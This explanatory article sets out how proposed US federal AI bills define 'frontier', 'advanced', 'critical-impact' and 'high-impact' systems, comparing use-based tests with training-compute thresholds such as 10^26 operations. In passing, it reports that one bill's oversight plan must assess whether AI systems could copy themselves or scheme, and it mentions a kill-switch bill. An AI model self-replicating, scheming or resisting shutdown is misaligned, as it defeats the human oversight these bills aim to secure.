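# Definitions of frontier, advanced and critical-impact AI in proposed federal legislation since 2023

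## How a bill decides which AI systems it covers

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have proposed bills that would impose special duties for only some artificial intelligence systems. These duties range from publishing a safety plan to submitting a model for government testing before its release. The bills differ in which systems they cover and in the terms they use for them, which include "frontier", "advanced" and "critical-impact". As of early December 2026, none of these bills had become law.

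### The coverage definition

A coverage definition is the clause that determines which systems or companies a bill's duties apply to. It usually appears in a list of definitions near the front and takes effect only through later sections that use the defined term. If a bill forbids the sale of an untested "advanced artificial intelligence system", the bill's definition of that phrase, rather than its ordinary meaning, determines which systems the ban covers.

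The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (a Missouri Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (a Connecticut Democrat) introduced in September 2025, is a simple example. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, require the most powerful developers to take part. According to the summary in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), bar anyone from deploying such a system unless its developer complies with the program, and set a penalty of $1,000,000 a day.

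Suppose two companies sell chatbots that customers use in the same way. The first company trained its model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the second with 0.9 × 10^26. Under this bill, the first company must go through the federal program before it sells anything, and a month of sales without doing so would expose it to penalties of about $30 million. The second company has no obligations under the bill. The chatbot's purpose, the company's wealth and the model's behavior don't affect the result.

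Bills often describe dangers that their coverage definitions don't mention. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also calls for a plan for permanent oversight. According to the copy of the text at Congress.wiki, the plan must analyze whether systems could serve as weapons, copy themselves, scheme or automate AI development. These dangers are the sponsors' reasons for wanting the program, but they don't determine which systems it covers. A model that could copy itself would fall outside the program if its training used fewer than 10^26 operations.

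Longer bills determine coverage through a series of definitions, each building on the last. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, starts from "artificial intelligence", narrows that to a "foundation model", and narrows that again to a "frontier model" by the amount of computation used in training. A company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". Above certain levels of revenue and spending, it becomes a "large" and then a "very large" frontier developer. A large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for an independent audit every year, while only very large ones are subject to review by a federally licensed assessor. A company's duties therefore depend on the whole series of definitions, and a change to one affects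 which companies fall under those that build on it.

The same bill is unusually explicit about the purpose of a coverage definition. It directs the responsible official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. A definition that is too broad imposes audits and paperwork on harmless products, while one that is too narrow leaves a dangerous system under no special duty.

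### The four tests

The bills draw the line in four ways, often in combination.

- **Use.** The test looks at what people do with a system. A bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2023 singles out "critical-impact" systems, for sensitive activities such as running critical infrastructure, and "high-impact" systems, which decide people's access to such things as housing, jobs and credit.
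- **Training compute.** The test counts the arithmetic that went into making a model, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does.
- **Developer size.** The test looks at the company's accounts. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act's rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, kept its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.
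- **Capability or risk.** The test asks what a system can do, or what harm it could cause. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which Barrett described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, and a ban of that kind has to rest on some account of how able a system must be to count.

These criteria require different evidence, which becomes available at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, while annual revenue is known at the end of the year. The use of a general-purpose system may become clear only after customers have it. Its capabilities may become clear only after someone tests for them, and the tests may miss some. The bills differ largely in whether they use a measure that is easy to check or one more directly related to the harm.

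### Training compute and foundation models

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. Computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous body of data. The calculations consist of additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of these operations. The bills usually refer to "integer or floating-point operations", which covers arithmetic on whole numbers and on numbers with a fractional part.

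For the language models behind chatbots, engineers have a rule of thumb: the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore takes about

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which would put it just over the line in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

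A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a bill's duties apply to a model. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the number performed per second. It excludes the computation the finished model uses to answer questions. A threshold of 10^26 operations entered federal policy through President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that total. A data center with 20,000 such chips could reach it in about 58 days if they all ran at full speed, which in practice they do not.

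Most bills take their basic definition of "artificial intelligence" from an existing statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401, which is broad enough to include a film recommender or a program that screens loan applications. Many then narrow their coverage to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, produce general output and can be adapted to many tasks. The model behind a general chatbot qualifies because it can draft a contract, translate a letter or write software, while a program trained only on chest X-rays to find tumors does not, however good it is. In most of the 2026 bills, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training compute also exceeds a stated threshold.

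### From draft to law

Any of these definitions may change several times before it takes legal effect. Some bills begin as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before formally introducing the bill. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026, and LawAI, a legal research institute, called it a discussion draft. According to Roll Call, Obernolte said the sponsors wanted to hear from experts and the public to strengthen the text before introducing it.

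When a bill is introduced, it gets a number, with the prefix H.R. in the House of Representatives or S. in the Senate, and goes to one or more committees. A committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to report the bill, which means sending it back to the full chamber with a recommendation. Most bills are never reported. To pass Congress, a bill needs a majority in both chambers for the same text. It is then enacted, or becomes law, if the president signs it or doesn't act by the deadline while Congress is in session, or if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto.

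The wording of the Obernolte–Trahan draft changed between the first two stages. The two sponsors and their allies introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill seven weeks later, which Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) presents as part of the same framework. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the June draft with state laws, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. The FRONTIER Act of July does require this. Its definition of a frontier developer also refers to a "subsection (l)", but the section numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 and has no such subsection. The twelfth definition, where the letter l would fall, is that of a frontier model, so the drafters presumably switched from letters to numbers and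 missed the reference. Such errors are common in newly introduced bills and are one reason to check which version of a text someone is describing.

Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end of it lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and has to start the process over. The 118th Congress sat from January 3, 2023 to January 3, 2025, and the 119th runs from then until January 3, 2027. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Thune–Klobuchar bill in July 2024, but the bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended. The bills still pending in early December 2026 had about four weeks left to become law.

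### From the 2023 framework to the bills of 2026

Before their 2025 bill, Hawley and Blumenthal had tried to single out the most advanced models without setting a numerical threshold, in a one-page framework for an AI law published in September 2023. It proposed that companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models should have to register with an independent oversight body, which would run a licensing system, and it gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as an example. The same requirement would apply to companies whose models served high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. According to techyes' *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end*, Blumenthal told a Senate hearing that he hoped Congress would pass licensing rules, though he could not control the pace of his colleagues.

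The framework could use GPT-4 as an example of the models it covered because its readers knew what GPT-4 was. A statute needs a rule that companies can apply to models nobody has built yet, and "sophisticated" is too vague for that. The framework therefore left open how to define the covered models, which every later bill has had to do. By 2025 the two senators had settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations.

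The number of proposals grew in 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). In November, three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a set of safety requirements for frontier AI. One of them, Don Beyer, said in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that they were still seeking advice on the text. A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

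*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted SAFE, MONITOR and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan as the three serious frontier bills then under consideration. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision. The version he introduced in July is H.R. 9925. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee.

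Popular summaries are unreliable about which AI systems these bills cover. LegisLetter's *AI regulation*, for instance, says the Hawley–Blumenthal bill concerns "high-impact AI systems". That term comes from the Thune–Klobuchar bill, which uses it for a quite different category of systems. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover a housing or credit system only if its training had used more than 10^26 operations.

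| Date | Bill | Sponsors | What it singles out, and by what test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 15, 2023 | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312 | Thune, Klobuchar | "Critical-impact" and "high-impact" AI systems; use | Approved in committee July 2024; lapsed Jan. 3, 2025 |
| Dec. 22, 2023 | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 6881 | Beyer, Eshoo | "Foundation model"; generality of the model | Lapsed Jan. 3, 2025 |
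| Sept. 29, 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal | "Advanced artificial intelligence system"; training compute | Introduced; no later action on LegisLetter's list in June 2026 |
| June 4, 2026 | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Obernolte, Trahan | "Frontier model" and its developer; training compute and company size | Discussion draft |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte, Trahan | "Frontier model" and its developer; training compute and company size | Pending in committee in Sept. 2026; Trahan's revision public by Dec. 4 |
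| July 23, 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | The most powerful AI systems, able to cause catastrophic harm | Introduced |
| Sept. 23, 2026 | Bill to ban superintelligence | Sanders | Artificial superintelligence; capability | Announced |
| Nov. 19, 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Frontier models | Outline in Nov.; discussion draft by Dec. 4 |
| Dec. 3, 2026 | MONITOR Act | Schiff | Advanced AI models, which would need approval before release | Announced for introduction Dec. 3 |

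## Critical-impact, high-impact and consequential uses

S. 3312, the Thune–Klobuchar bill, is the fullest example of a federal bill that sorts AI systems by use. Thune introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), on November 15, 2023, with Klobuchar and four other senators as cosponsors. The Senate Commerce Committee reported a full replacement, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), on December 18, 2024. The bill lapsed 16 days later, so neither version became law.

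Both versions use the same two labels: critical-impact for sensitive activities, and high-impact for decisions about people's access to things like housing. The critical-impact label carries heavier duties.

### The definitions of 2023

Under the 2023 text, an AI system is critical-impact if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its purpose is not solely to serve the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency.
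- Someone uses it, or intends to use it, to make decisions that have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on one of three activities: the collection of people's biometric data (such as face scans) by identification systems without their consent, the direct management and operation of critical infrastructure or space-based infrastructure, and criminal justice.
- That use poses a significant risk to safety or to rights under the Constitution.

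The high-impact definition has the same defense and intelligence exemption and the same risk condition as the critical-impact definition, but its other condition differs. The system's maker must have "specifically developed" it to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. By contrast, a system can become critical-impact through how people use it.

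The bill does not define a "legal or similarly significant effect". European data protection law uses nearly the same words for automated decisions about individuals. Under that law, a legal effect changes someone's rights or status, such as the loss of a benefit. A similarly significant effect is comparably serious but leaves the person's legal position unchanged, such as the automatic refusal of a loan application. The phrase suits the high-impact list, where every decision concerns a person, better than the critical-impact list. Software that opens a circuit breaker on a power grid has a physical effect, and a court would have to decide whether that is "similarly significant" to a legal one.

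The risk condition is hard to meet because the 2023 text defines a significant risk as a danger to individuals that combines severity, intensity, a high probability and a long duration. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, objected in *AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* that many major AI risks are severe but improbable, such as the failure of a system that manages critical infrastructure. (The memo is dated May 16, 2023, presumably a slip for 2024, since the bill did not exist until November 2023.) Read literally, the definition would exclude grid software with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of blacking out a whole region.

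The reference to constitutional rights is narrow too. The Constitution mostly restrains governments, but most of the landlords, employers and lenders on the high-impact list are private. A statute, the Fair Housing Act, forbids private landlords from rejecting tenants because of their race, so a rental algorithm could violate it without putting any constitutional right at risk.

### What each label requires

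The deployer of a high-impact system, roughly the organization that operates it, would have to send the Secretary of Commerce a transparency report before deployment, every year afterwards, and after any material change in the system's purpose or the type of data it handles. In the 2023 text, the report describes the system's purpose, intended uses, benefits and inputs, the tests the deployer ran beforehand, and its plans for monitoring. If a deployer fails to file, the Secretary orders it to do so and may begin enforcement only if 15 more days pass without a report.

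The deployer of a critical-impact system must carry out a risk management assessment at least 30 days before making the system publicly available, and update the assessment at least every two years. It must send the Secretary a report outlining each assessment within 90 days of finishing it. The Secretary may ask for more information, but may not prohibit the deployer from making the system available because of anything in the report.

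Deployers of critical-impact systems would also have to certify that their own systems comply with standards for testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The Secretary would issue these standards with advice from a committee of up to 15 people. The bill doesn't require outside inspection, which the Future of Life Institute considered perhaps its most worrying feature, pointing out that airplanes aren't certified this way. The duty would also take time to start. The Secretary would have a year to write a three-year plan, couldn't issue standards before submitting it, and would normally have to allow at least 180 days before a standard takes effect.

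The maximum penalty in the 2023 text is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction on which the violation is based, whichever is greater. The Future of Life Institute calculated that $300,000 is 0.00014% of Microsoft's annual revenue. The Secretary could forbid deployment only if the violation was intentional. Deployers could withhold trade secrets and confidential business information from their reports, and the institute warned that the Secretary would have no way to detect the omissions.

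### Developers and deployers

The 2023 text defines a deployer as an entity that uses or operates an AI system, for itself or for third parties, unless it is solely an end user. It defines a developer as an entity that designs, codes, produces or owns the system as a "baseline model" and does not deploy it. A company that builds a model and also operates it therefore counts only as a deployer.

A developer's main duty is to supply information. If a developer agrees by contract or license to provide its technology to the deployer of a critical-impact or high-impact system, it must give the deployer the information the deployer needs to comply. This includes an overview of the training data, including any copyrighted or personal material, and a description of the model's size and architecture. The developer must also disclose the model's known capabilities and risks and list its permitted,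 restricted and prohibited uses.

The assessment and certification duties apply to a "critical-impact AI organization", which the bill defines as a nongovernmental deployer of a critical-impact system. This leaves a gap in criminal justice, where many deployers are public bodies. A police department that ran face recognition software on its own computers could be using a critical-impact system without being subject to these duties. If a vendor ran the same software for the department, the vendor would be the deployer and would be subject to them.

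### What the committee changed

The version the committee reported in December 2024 keeps the two labels but rewrites almost everything under them. It also has a new definition of an AI system, as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, which is close to the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses. Software that only applies rules a programmer wrote by hand may fall outside this definition.

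The most important change is to the definition of high-impact systems, where "specifically deployed" replaced "specifically developed". The test now depends on how the deployer uses a system rather than what its developer intended. A landlord who uses a general chatbot to screen tenants can meet the new condition, but under the old one the landlord could argue that nobody had developed the chatbot for that purpose.

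The committee also dropped the "legal or similarly significant effect" test. A high-impact system must now make the decision or "substantially replace" human discretion, while a critical-impact system need only "facilitate" a human decision. If a bank employee weighs a software-generated score along with other evidence when deciding on a loan, the software only facilitates the decision and probably isn't high-impact. Software that gives a judge a similar score for use in sentencing could be critical-impact. Many companies keep a person somewhere in the process, so leaving "facilitate" out of the high-impact definition could exclude a large share of scoring tools.

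The 2024 high-impact list also adds government services. On the critical-impact list, the biometric item now covers analyzing data as well as collecting it, the criminal justice item covers only the actions of governments and their contractors, and space-based infrastructure is gone. Other infrastructure counts only if the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined that it is critical and it belongs to one of six kinds: transportation, energy, electricity, communications, manufacturing, or the supply and production of water and hazardous materials. Software that runs a payment network could have qualified in 2023, but would have a much weaker claim under the 2024 list, which names neither finance nor health care.

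The safety half of the risk condition became easier to meet, while the rights half became harder. A significant risk now means a risk of severe, high-intensity or long-duration harm, or a high probability of substantial harm, so an unlikely catastrophe qualifies. The Future of Life Institute had asked for nearly this change. On rights, it is no longer enough that a system "poses a significant risk" to them. Its use must be one that "violates" them. For high-impact systems, the committee partly made up for this by adding rights under federal law, which brings in the Fair Housing Act and similar statutes. It left this addition out when repeating the definition in a later section on guidelines for federal agencies, so the bill defines "high-impact" in two slightly different ways.

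The word "violates" gives deployers a reason not to report. A deployer must file its transparency report before it starts using a system, but unless the system endangers safety, the duty applies only if the use violates someone's rights. A company that filed on that ground would come close to admitting a violation, so most would presumably conclude that their systems were lawful and file nothing. The Future of Life Institute had raised a milder form of this problem with the 2023 text, which let a company avoid assessment by not expecting a significant risk, or by claiming not to expect one. It recommended presuming that any system in these fields was risky and using the assessment to determine how risky, but the committee did not adopt that recommendation.

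Several smaller edits affect who owes the duties:

- A company that substantially modifies a system, or trains it on new data, now counts as a deployer.
- An entity is an "end user", and so exempt, only if it obtained the system from a deployer that files the required report or assessment, and did not substantially modify it. In 2023 the term had no definition.
- A new section 209 applies both sets of duties to an entity that is both developer and deployer. The definition of a developer still excludes anyone who deploys the same system, so it isn't clear when section 209 would apply.
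- The assessment is now due before a critical-impact system is "deployed or made publicly available". The 2023 text mentioned only public availability, which a utility's control software may never have.
- A company that already manages its risks under another federal agency's rules or guidance automatically complies with the high-impact section. For many banks, the label would therefore add little.

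The 2023 text required assessments to describe "the critical-impact artificial intelligence system or critical-impact foundation model". The committee also removed the second term, which the bill neither defined nor attached any duties to. The term may be left over from a draft that would have covered general-purpose models directly.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Two other bills define coverage by the decisions that software makes about people, and both have broader lists than S. 3312. The Algorithmic Accountability Act dates back to 2019, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supports it. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023) in September 2023 and the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in June 2025, with the same definitions in both.

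The bill defines an "automated decision system" as any software or process whose computation serves as a basis for a decision or judgment, excluding only background services such as web hosting and data storage. The system need not involve AI, and a formula in a spreadsheet could qualify. A "critical decision" is one with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on a consumer's life. The effect must relate to the cost, terms or availability of, or access to, education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing, legal services or any comparable service that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adds. An "augmented critical decision process" is any activity that uses an automated decision system to make a critical decision.

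These terms would cover a very large number of businesses, so the bill limits its duties by company size. A company that deploys an augmented critical decision process is covered if it meets at least one of these tests:

- It averaged more than $50 million in annual gross receipts, or had more than $250 million in equity value, over the previous three tax years.
- It uses identifying information about more than one million consumers, households or devices to develop or deploy such systems.
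- A company that meets either of those tests substantially owns, operates or controls it.

A lower threshold applies to suppliers. A company with more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value is covered if it deploys a system that it built for a large company's critical decisions, or that it reasonably expects a large company to use for them. "Deploy" includes offering a system for sale or license. A company that meets these criteria stays covered for three years.

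The bill covers only companies under the FTC's general jurisdiction, which excludes banks. Its financial services entry therefore applies to mortgage brokers and other nonbank lenders, but not to the banks that compete with them.

The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. The rules would require impact assessments before and after deployment, an annual summary report to the FTC, and an attempt to eliminate or reduce any likely material harm the assessments reveal. In September 2026, LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the June 2025 referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the bill's latest action.

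### The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act

Senator Ed Markey (D-MA) sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024* (2024) and introduced a new version, S. 3308, on December 2, 2025. Representative Yvette Clarke (D-NY) introduced the House version, H.R. 6356, the same day. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) listed no action on the Senate bill after its referral to committee that day.

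AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces the House text of the bill, whose central term is "consequential action". This means an act likely to have a material effect on access to, eligibility for, or the cost or terms of anything in 12 listed areas. A "covered algorithm" is a process derived from machine learning, or from techniques of similar or greater complexity, that makes a decision in connection with a consequential action, facilitates a human decision, or produces or ranks information that forms an integral part of the action. The bill has no size test.

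Developers and deployers may not offer or use a covered algorithm in a way that discriminates in these areas. Before deployment, both must judge whether harm is plausible. If it is, they must hire an independent auditor for a full evaluation. If not, they must send the FTC a record of their reasons. This bill therefore still covers a company that sees no risk in its system, whereas S. 3312 requires no filing from such a company.

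The bill also differs from S. 3312 in how it treats developers. A company can be both a developer and a deployer. It counts as a developer if its algorithm is "intended or reasonably likely" to serve as a covered algorithm, including one built for a government to use, but a deployer is someone who uses the algorithm for a "commercial act". A police department with its own face recognition software would probably not be a deployer, though the company that made the software would be a developer.

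Markey and Clarke narrowed some of the 2024 wording, under which an algorithm qualified if it created any "product or information" with respect to a consequential action. Under the 2025 text, that product or information must be an integral part of the action. They also dropped advocacy for political candidates from the elections entry and added immigration determinations and mortgage lending elsewhere.

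### How the lists differ

| Area | S. 3312 (2024 text) | Algorithmic Accountability Act (2025) | AI Civil Rights Act (2025 House text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, employment, education, health care | High-impact | Yes | Yes |
| Credit | High-impact | Yes, under financial services | Yes |
| Insurance | High-impact | Not named | Yes |
| Government services or benefits | High-impact | Not named | Yes |
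| A household's access to utilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Legal services, arbitration | No | Yes | Arbitration and findings of guilt or liability |
| Criminal justice | Critical-impact | Not named | Yes |
| Collection of biometric data without consent | Critical-impact | Not named | No separate entry |
| Operation of critical infrastructure | Critical-impact | Not named | Not named |
| Elections | No | Not named | Yes |
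| Businesses open to the public | No | Not named | Yes |
| Comparable decisions that the FTC adds | No | Yes | Yes |

S. 3312 is the only one of the three bills written to cover the systems that run public services as well as decisions about individuals. If an electric company used one program to balance its grid and another to choose which households to disconnect for unpaid bills, the grid program could be critical-impact under S. 3312, but the disconnection program would be neither critical-impact nor high-impact. The other two bills clearly cover the disconnection program. They may not cover the grid program, although a program that chose which neighborhoods to black out in a shortage would have a material effect on people's access to electricity.

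The bills also differ in which effects they count. The high-impact definition refers only to a person's access to something, such as credit, while the other two bills include its cost and terms. An algorithm that approves every borrower but sets some borrowers' interest rates twice as high has arguably not decided anyone's access to credit, but both of the other bills would plainly cover it.

### One language model, two uses

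A hypothetical property company with $80 million in annual receipts licenses a general-purpose language model. Its leasing office has the model score each rental application from 1 to 10, and its software automatically rejects any application that scores below 4. Its marketing staff use the same model to write apartment listings.

Under the 2023 text of S. 3312, the screening probably falls outside the high-impact category because the model's developer did not build it to choose tenants. The company arguably developed its own screening system by adding instructions and a cutoff score, but the use would still have to endanger safety or constitutional rights. Under the 2024 text, the company has specifically deployed the system for housing decisions, and the automatic rejections are decisions. The system is therefore high-impact if its use also violates federal law or poses a significant risk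 to safety. If the model marks down families with children in a way that breaks the Fair Housing Act, the system qualifies and the company should have filed a report before using it. If the scoring is lawful and endangers nobody, the company doesn't have to file. A company can't tell which case applies without testing the system, and the bill doesn't require testing until the system is high-impact.

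If a leasing agent reads the scores and makes the decisions, the system is probably no longer high-impact, because it doesn't replace human discretion. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would still cover it, since the score is a basis for the decision and the company's receipts exceed $50 million. If the company had receipts of $30 million, a modest equity value, data on 40,000 people and no large owner, that bill would not apply either, even though applicants would be scored the same way. The AI Civil Rights Act would cover the screening at any company size, with or without the agent.

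The listings are neither critical-impact nor high-impact under either version of S. 3312. The 2023 text separately requires websites to tell users when generative AI produced what they see, and the company, with $80 million in receipts, would be too large for the small-business exemption. The 2024 text applies that rule only to platforms for user-generated content. Writing a listing isn't a critical decision under the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The AI Civil Rights Act is less clear, because a listing is information about housing and may or may not form an integral part of a consequential action. An algorithm that chose which people saw the listing would qualify more easily, since the bill expressly covers the display and delivery of information.

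### The case for defining systems by use

The main attraction of these definitions is that they can treat two uses of the same model differently, as the property company example shows. The company can correct a mistake in a listing, but a mistake in screening can cause a family to lose its home. A definition based only on the model has to treat both uses alike.

Small programs can also do serious harm. The leasing office could replace its language model with a simple statistical formula that weighs 50 facts about each applicant. Training it with 100 passes through a million past applications would take on the order of

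6 × 50 × 10^6 × 100 = 3 × 10^10 operations,

which a laptop can finish in seconds. That is about three quadrillion times less than a compute threshold of 10^26, yet the formula could reject the same families.

Wyden and the bill's other sponsors similarly argue for it by pointing to existing problems. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 Summary* calls the bill a "targeted response" to these problems and contrasts it with proposals for new agencies and burdensome licensing. In a release from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2023), Senator Elizabeth Warren said the algorithms behind decisions on jobs and loans are too often flawed and amplify bias.

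A use-based definition covers a program only if it lists what the program is used for. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan state system called MiDAS, which used no large AI model, wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The 2023 text of S. 3312 did not list government services, so it would not have covered a system like this. The 2024 text lists them, but its narrower definition of AI may exclude software that follows fixed rules. The Algorithmic Accountability Act defines software broadly enough to include MiDAS, but doesn't list public benefits or apply to state agencies. The AI Civil Rights Act lists benefits and covers companies that build systems for governments, but only if the software is complex enough to count as a covered algorithm.

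### General-purpose models

The main objection to use-based definitions is that a general-purpose model has no particular use when its developer releases it. The Future of Life Institute noted that people had found hundreds of uses for GPT-4 that its developers had not intended or anticipated. A definition that depends on actual or intended use could therefore miss a model until someone had used it in a sensitive field. The institute recommended counting reasonably expected uses as well. It also argued that any general-purpose system above a certain capability level carries an inherent risk of dangerous behavior, and that the critical-impact category should include every system more capable than GPT-4.

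Defenders of use-based definitions can reply that the duties still apply to any person or company that deploys a general model for a listed purpose, whatever the developer intended. MeriTalk's *Sen. Wyden Reintroduces AI Bias Bill* (2023) reported that the Algorithmic Accountability Act applies to generative AI systems used for critical decisions.

For decisions about individuals, this reply is largely right, and the committee's changes to S. 3312 made it stronger. Under the 2023 text, a landlord who had a public chatbot choose tenants from their rental applications could have claimed to be solely an end user. The 2024 text allows that exemption only if the chatbot's provider has filed a report or assessment, which it would have no reason to do for a general chatbot, so the landlord is a deployer. The other two bills also cover the developer of a general model if it reasonably expects a large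 company to use the model for critical decisions, or if such a use is reasonably likely. This is close to what the institute asked for, so its complaint about intended use applies mainly to S. 3312.

The reply is weaker on whether deployers have enough information. A deployer knows how it uses a model but may know little about how the model works, and S. 3312 requires a developer to explain this only if it has agreed to provide technology or services to that deployer. A company that downloads a model's published weights may have no such agreement, and would then have to assess another developer's system without the training records.

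The reply fails for harms that involve no listed use. If a criminal uses a general model to write malware or plan a biological attack, no tenant, borrower or power plant operator is involved, so no duty applies beforehand, and the criminal could not be expected to file a transparency report. None of the three bills would require the developer to test for these abilities before release. The institute proposed covering the most capable models directly to address such dangers.

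The proposal's GPT-4 threshold would no longer single out the most advanced systems, because by December 2026 many models were more capable than GPT-4, including some that anyone can download. The critical-impact duties also apply to deployers, and the institute wanted to keep those duties while extending them to developers. A bakery that ran a customer service chatbot on a model above the threshold might have had to complete a risk management assessment 30 days before switching it on. To cover the most capable models without covering every business that uses one, a bill has to place its duties on the developer and define the models by something other than their use.

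## Compute thresholds and the figure of 10^26

Most bills that define covered models by something other than their use rely on a compute threshold, usually 10^26 operations. The number comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required companies to report to the government on models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".

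When the order came out, its threshold was higher than the compute used to train any known model. GPT-4, then seven months old and the strongest known model, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations by the usual outside estimate, about a fifth of the threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the leading models of late 2026 take roughly 10^27 operations, about ten times the threshold.

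### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token applies to a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

Meta published the figures for its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

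6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

To reach the 10^26 line, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (4.1 × 10^13) = 1.0 × 10^26 operations.

An inspector who didn't know the size of the model or its training data could estimate the computation from the hardware instead. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at the usual precision. At full speed, those chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. But they spent much of their time waiting for data and for one another, and Meta put their useful output at around 40% of the maximum. That gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations, within about 16% of the first estimate. An inspector with only the chip records couldn't have been sure whether the model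 exceeded the threshold.

The formula needs adjusting for a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a small part of the model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Using all trillion parameters in the formula would give 9.3 × 10^25, which is about 31 times too high and just below the 10^26 threshold.

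Even with good records, engineers can disagree about which operations to count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. If they recalculate everything, training takes about eight operations per parameter per token rather than six. A model that needs 9 × 10^25 operations by the standard formula would take 1.2 × 10^26 on the actual chips. A statute that refers only to operations used in training seems to include the repeated ones, although they add nothing to what the model learns. The difference matters only for models near the threshold, but developers that want to avoid the law have a reason to train models just below it.

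### The test in S. 2938

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, takes its threshold of more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations almost word for word from the executive order. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but only Congress could put it into effect. The bill adds no condition about what the system is for or how general it is, so a weather model would count if its training exceeded the threshold.

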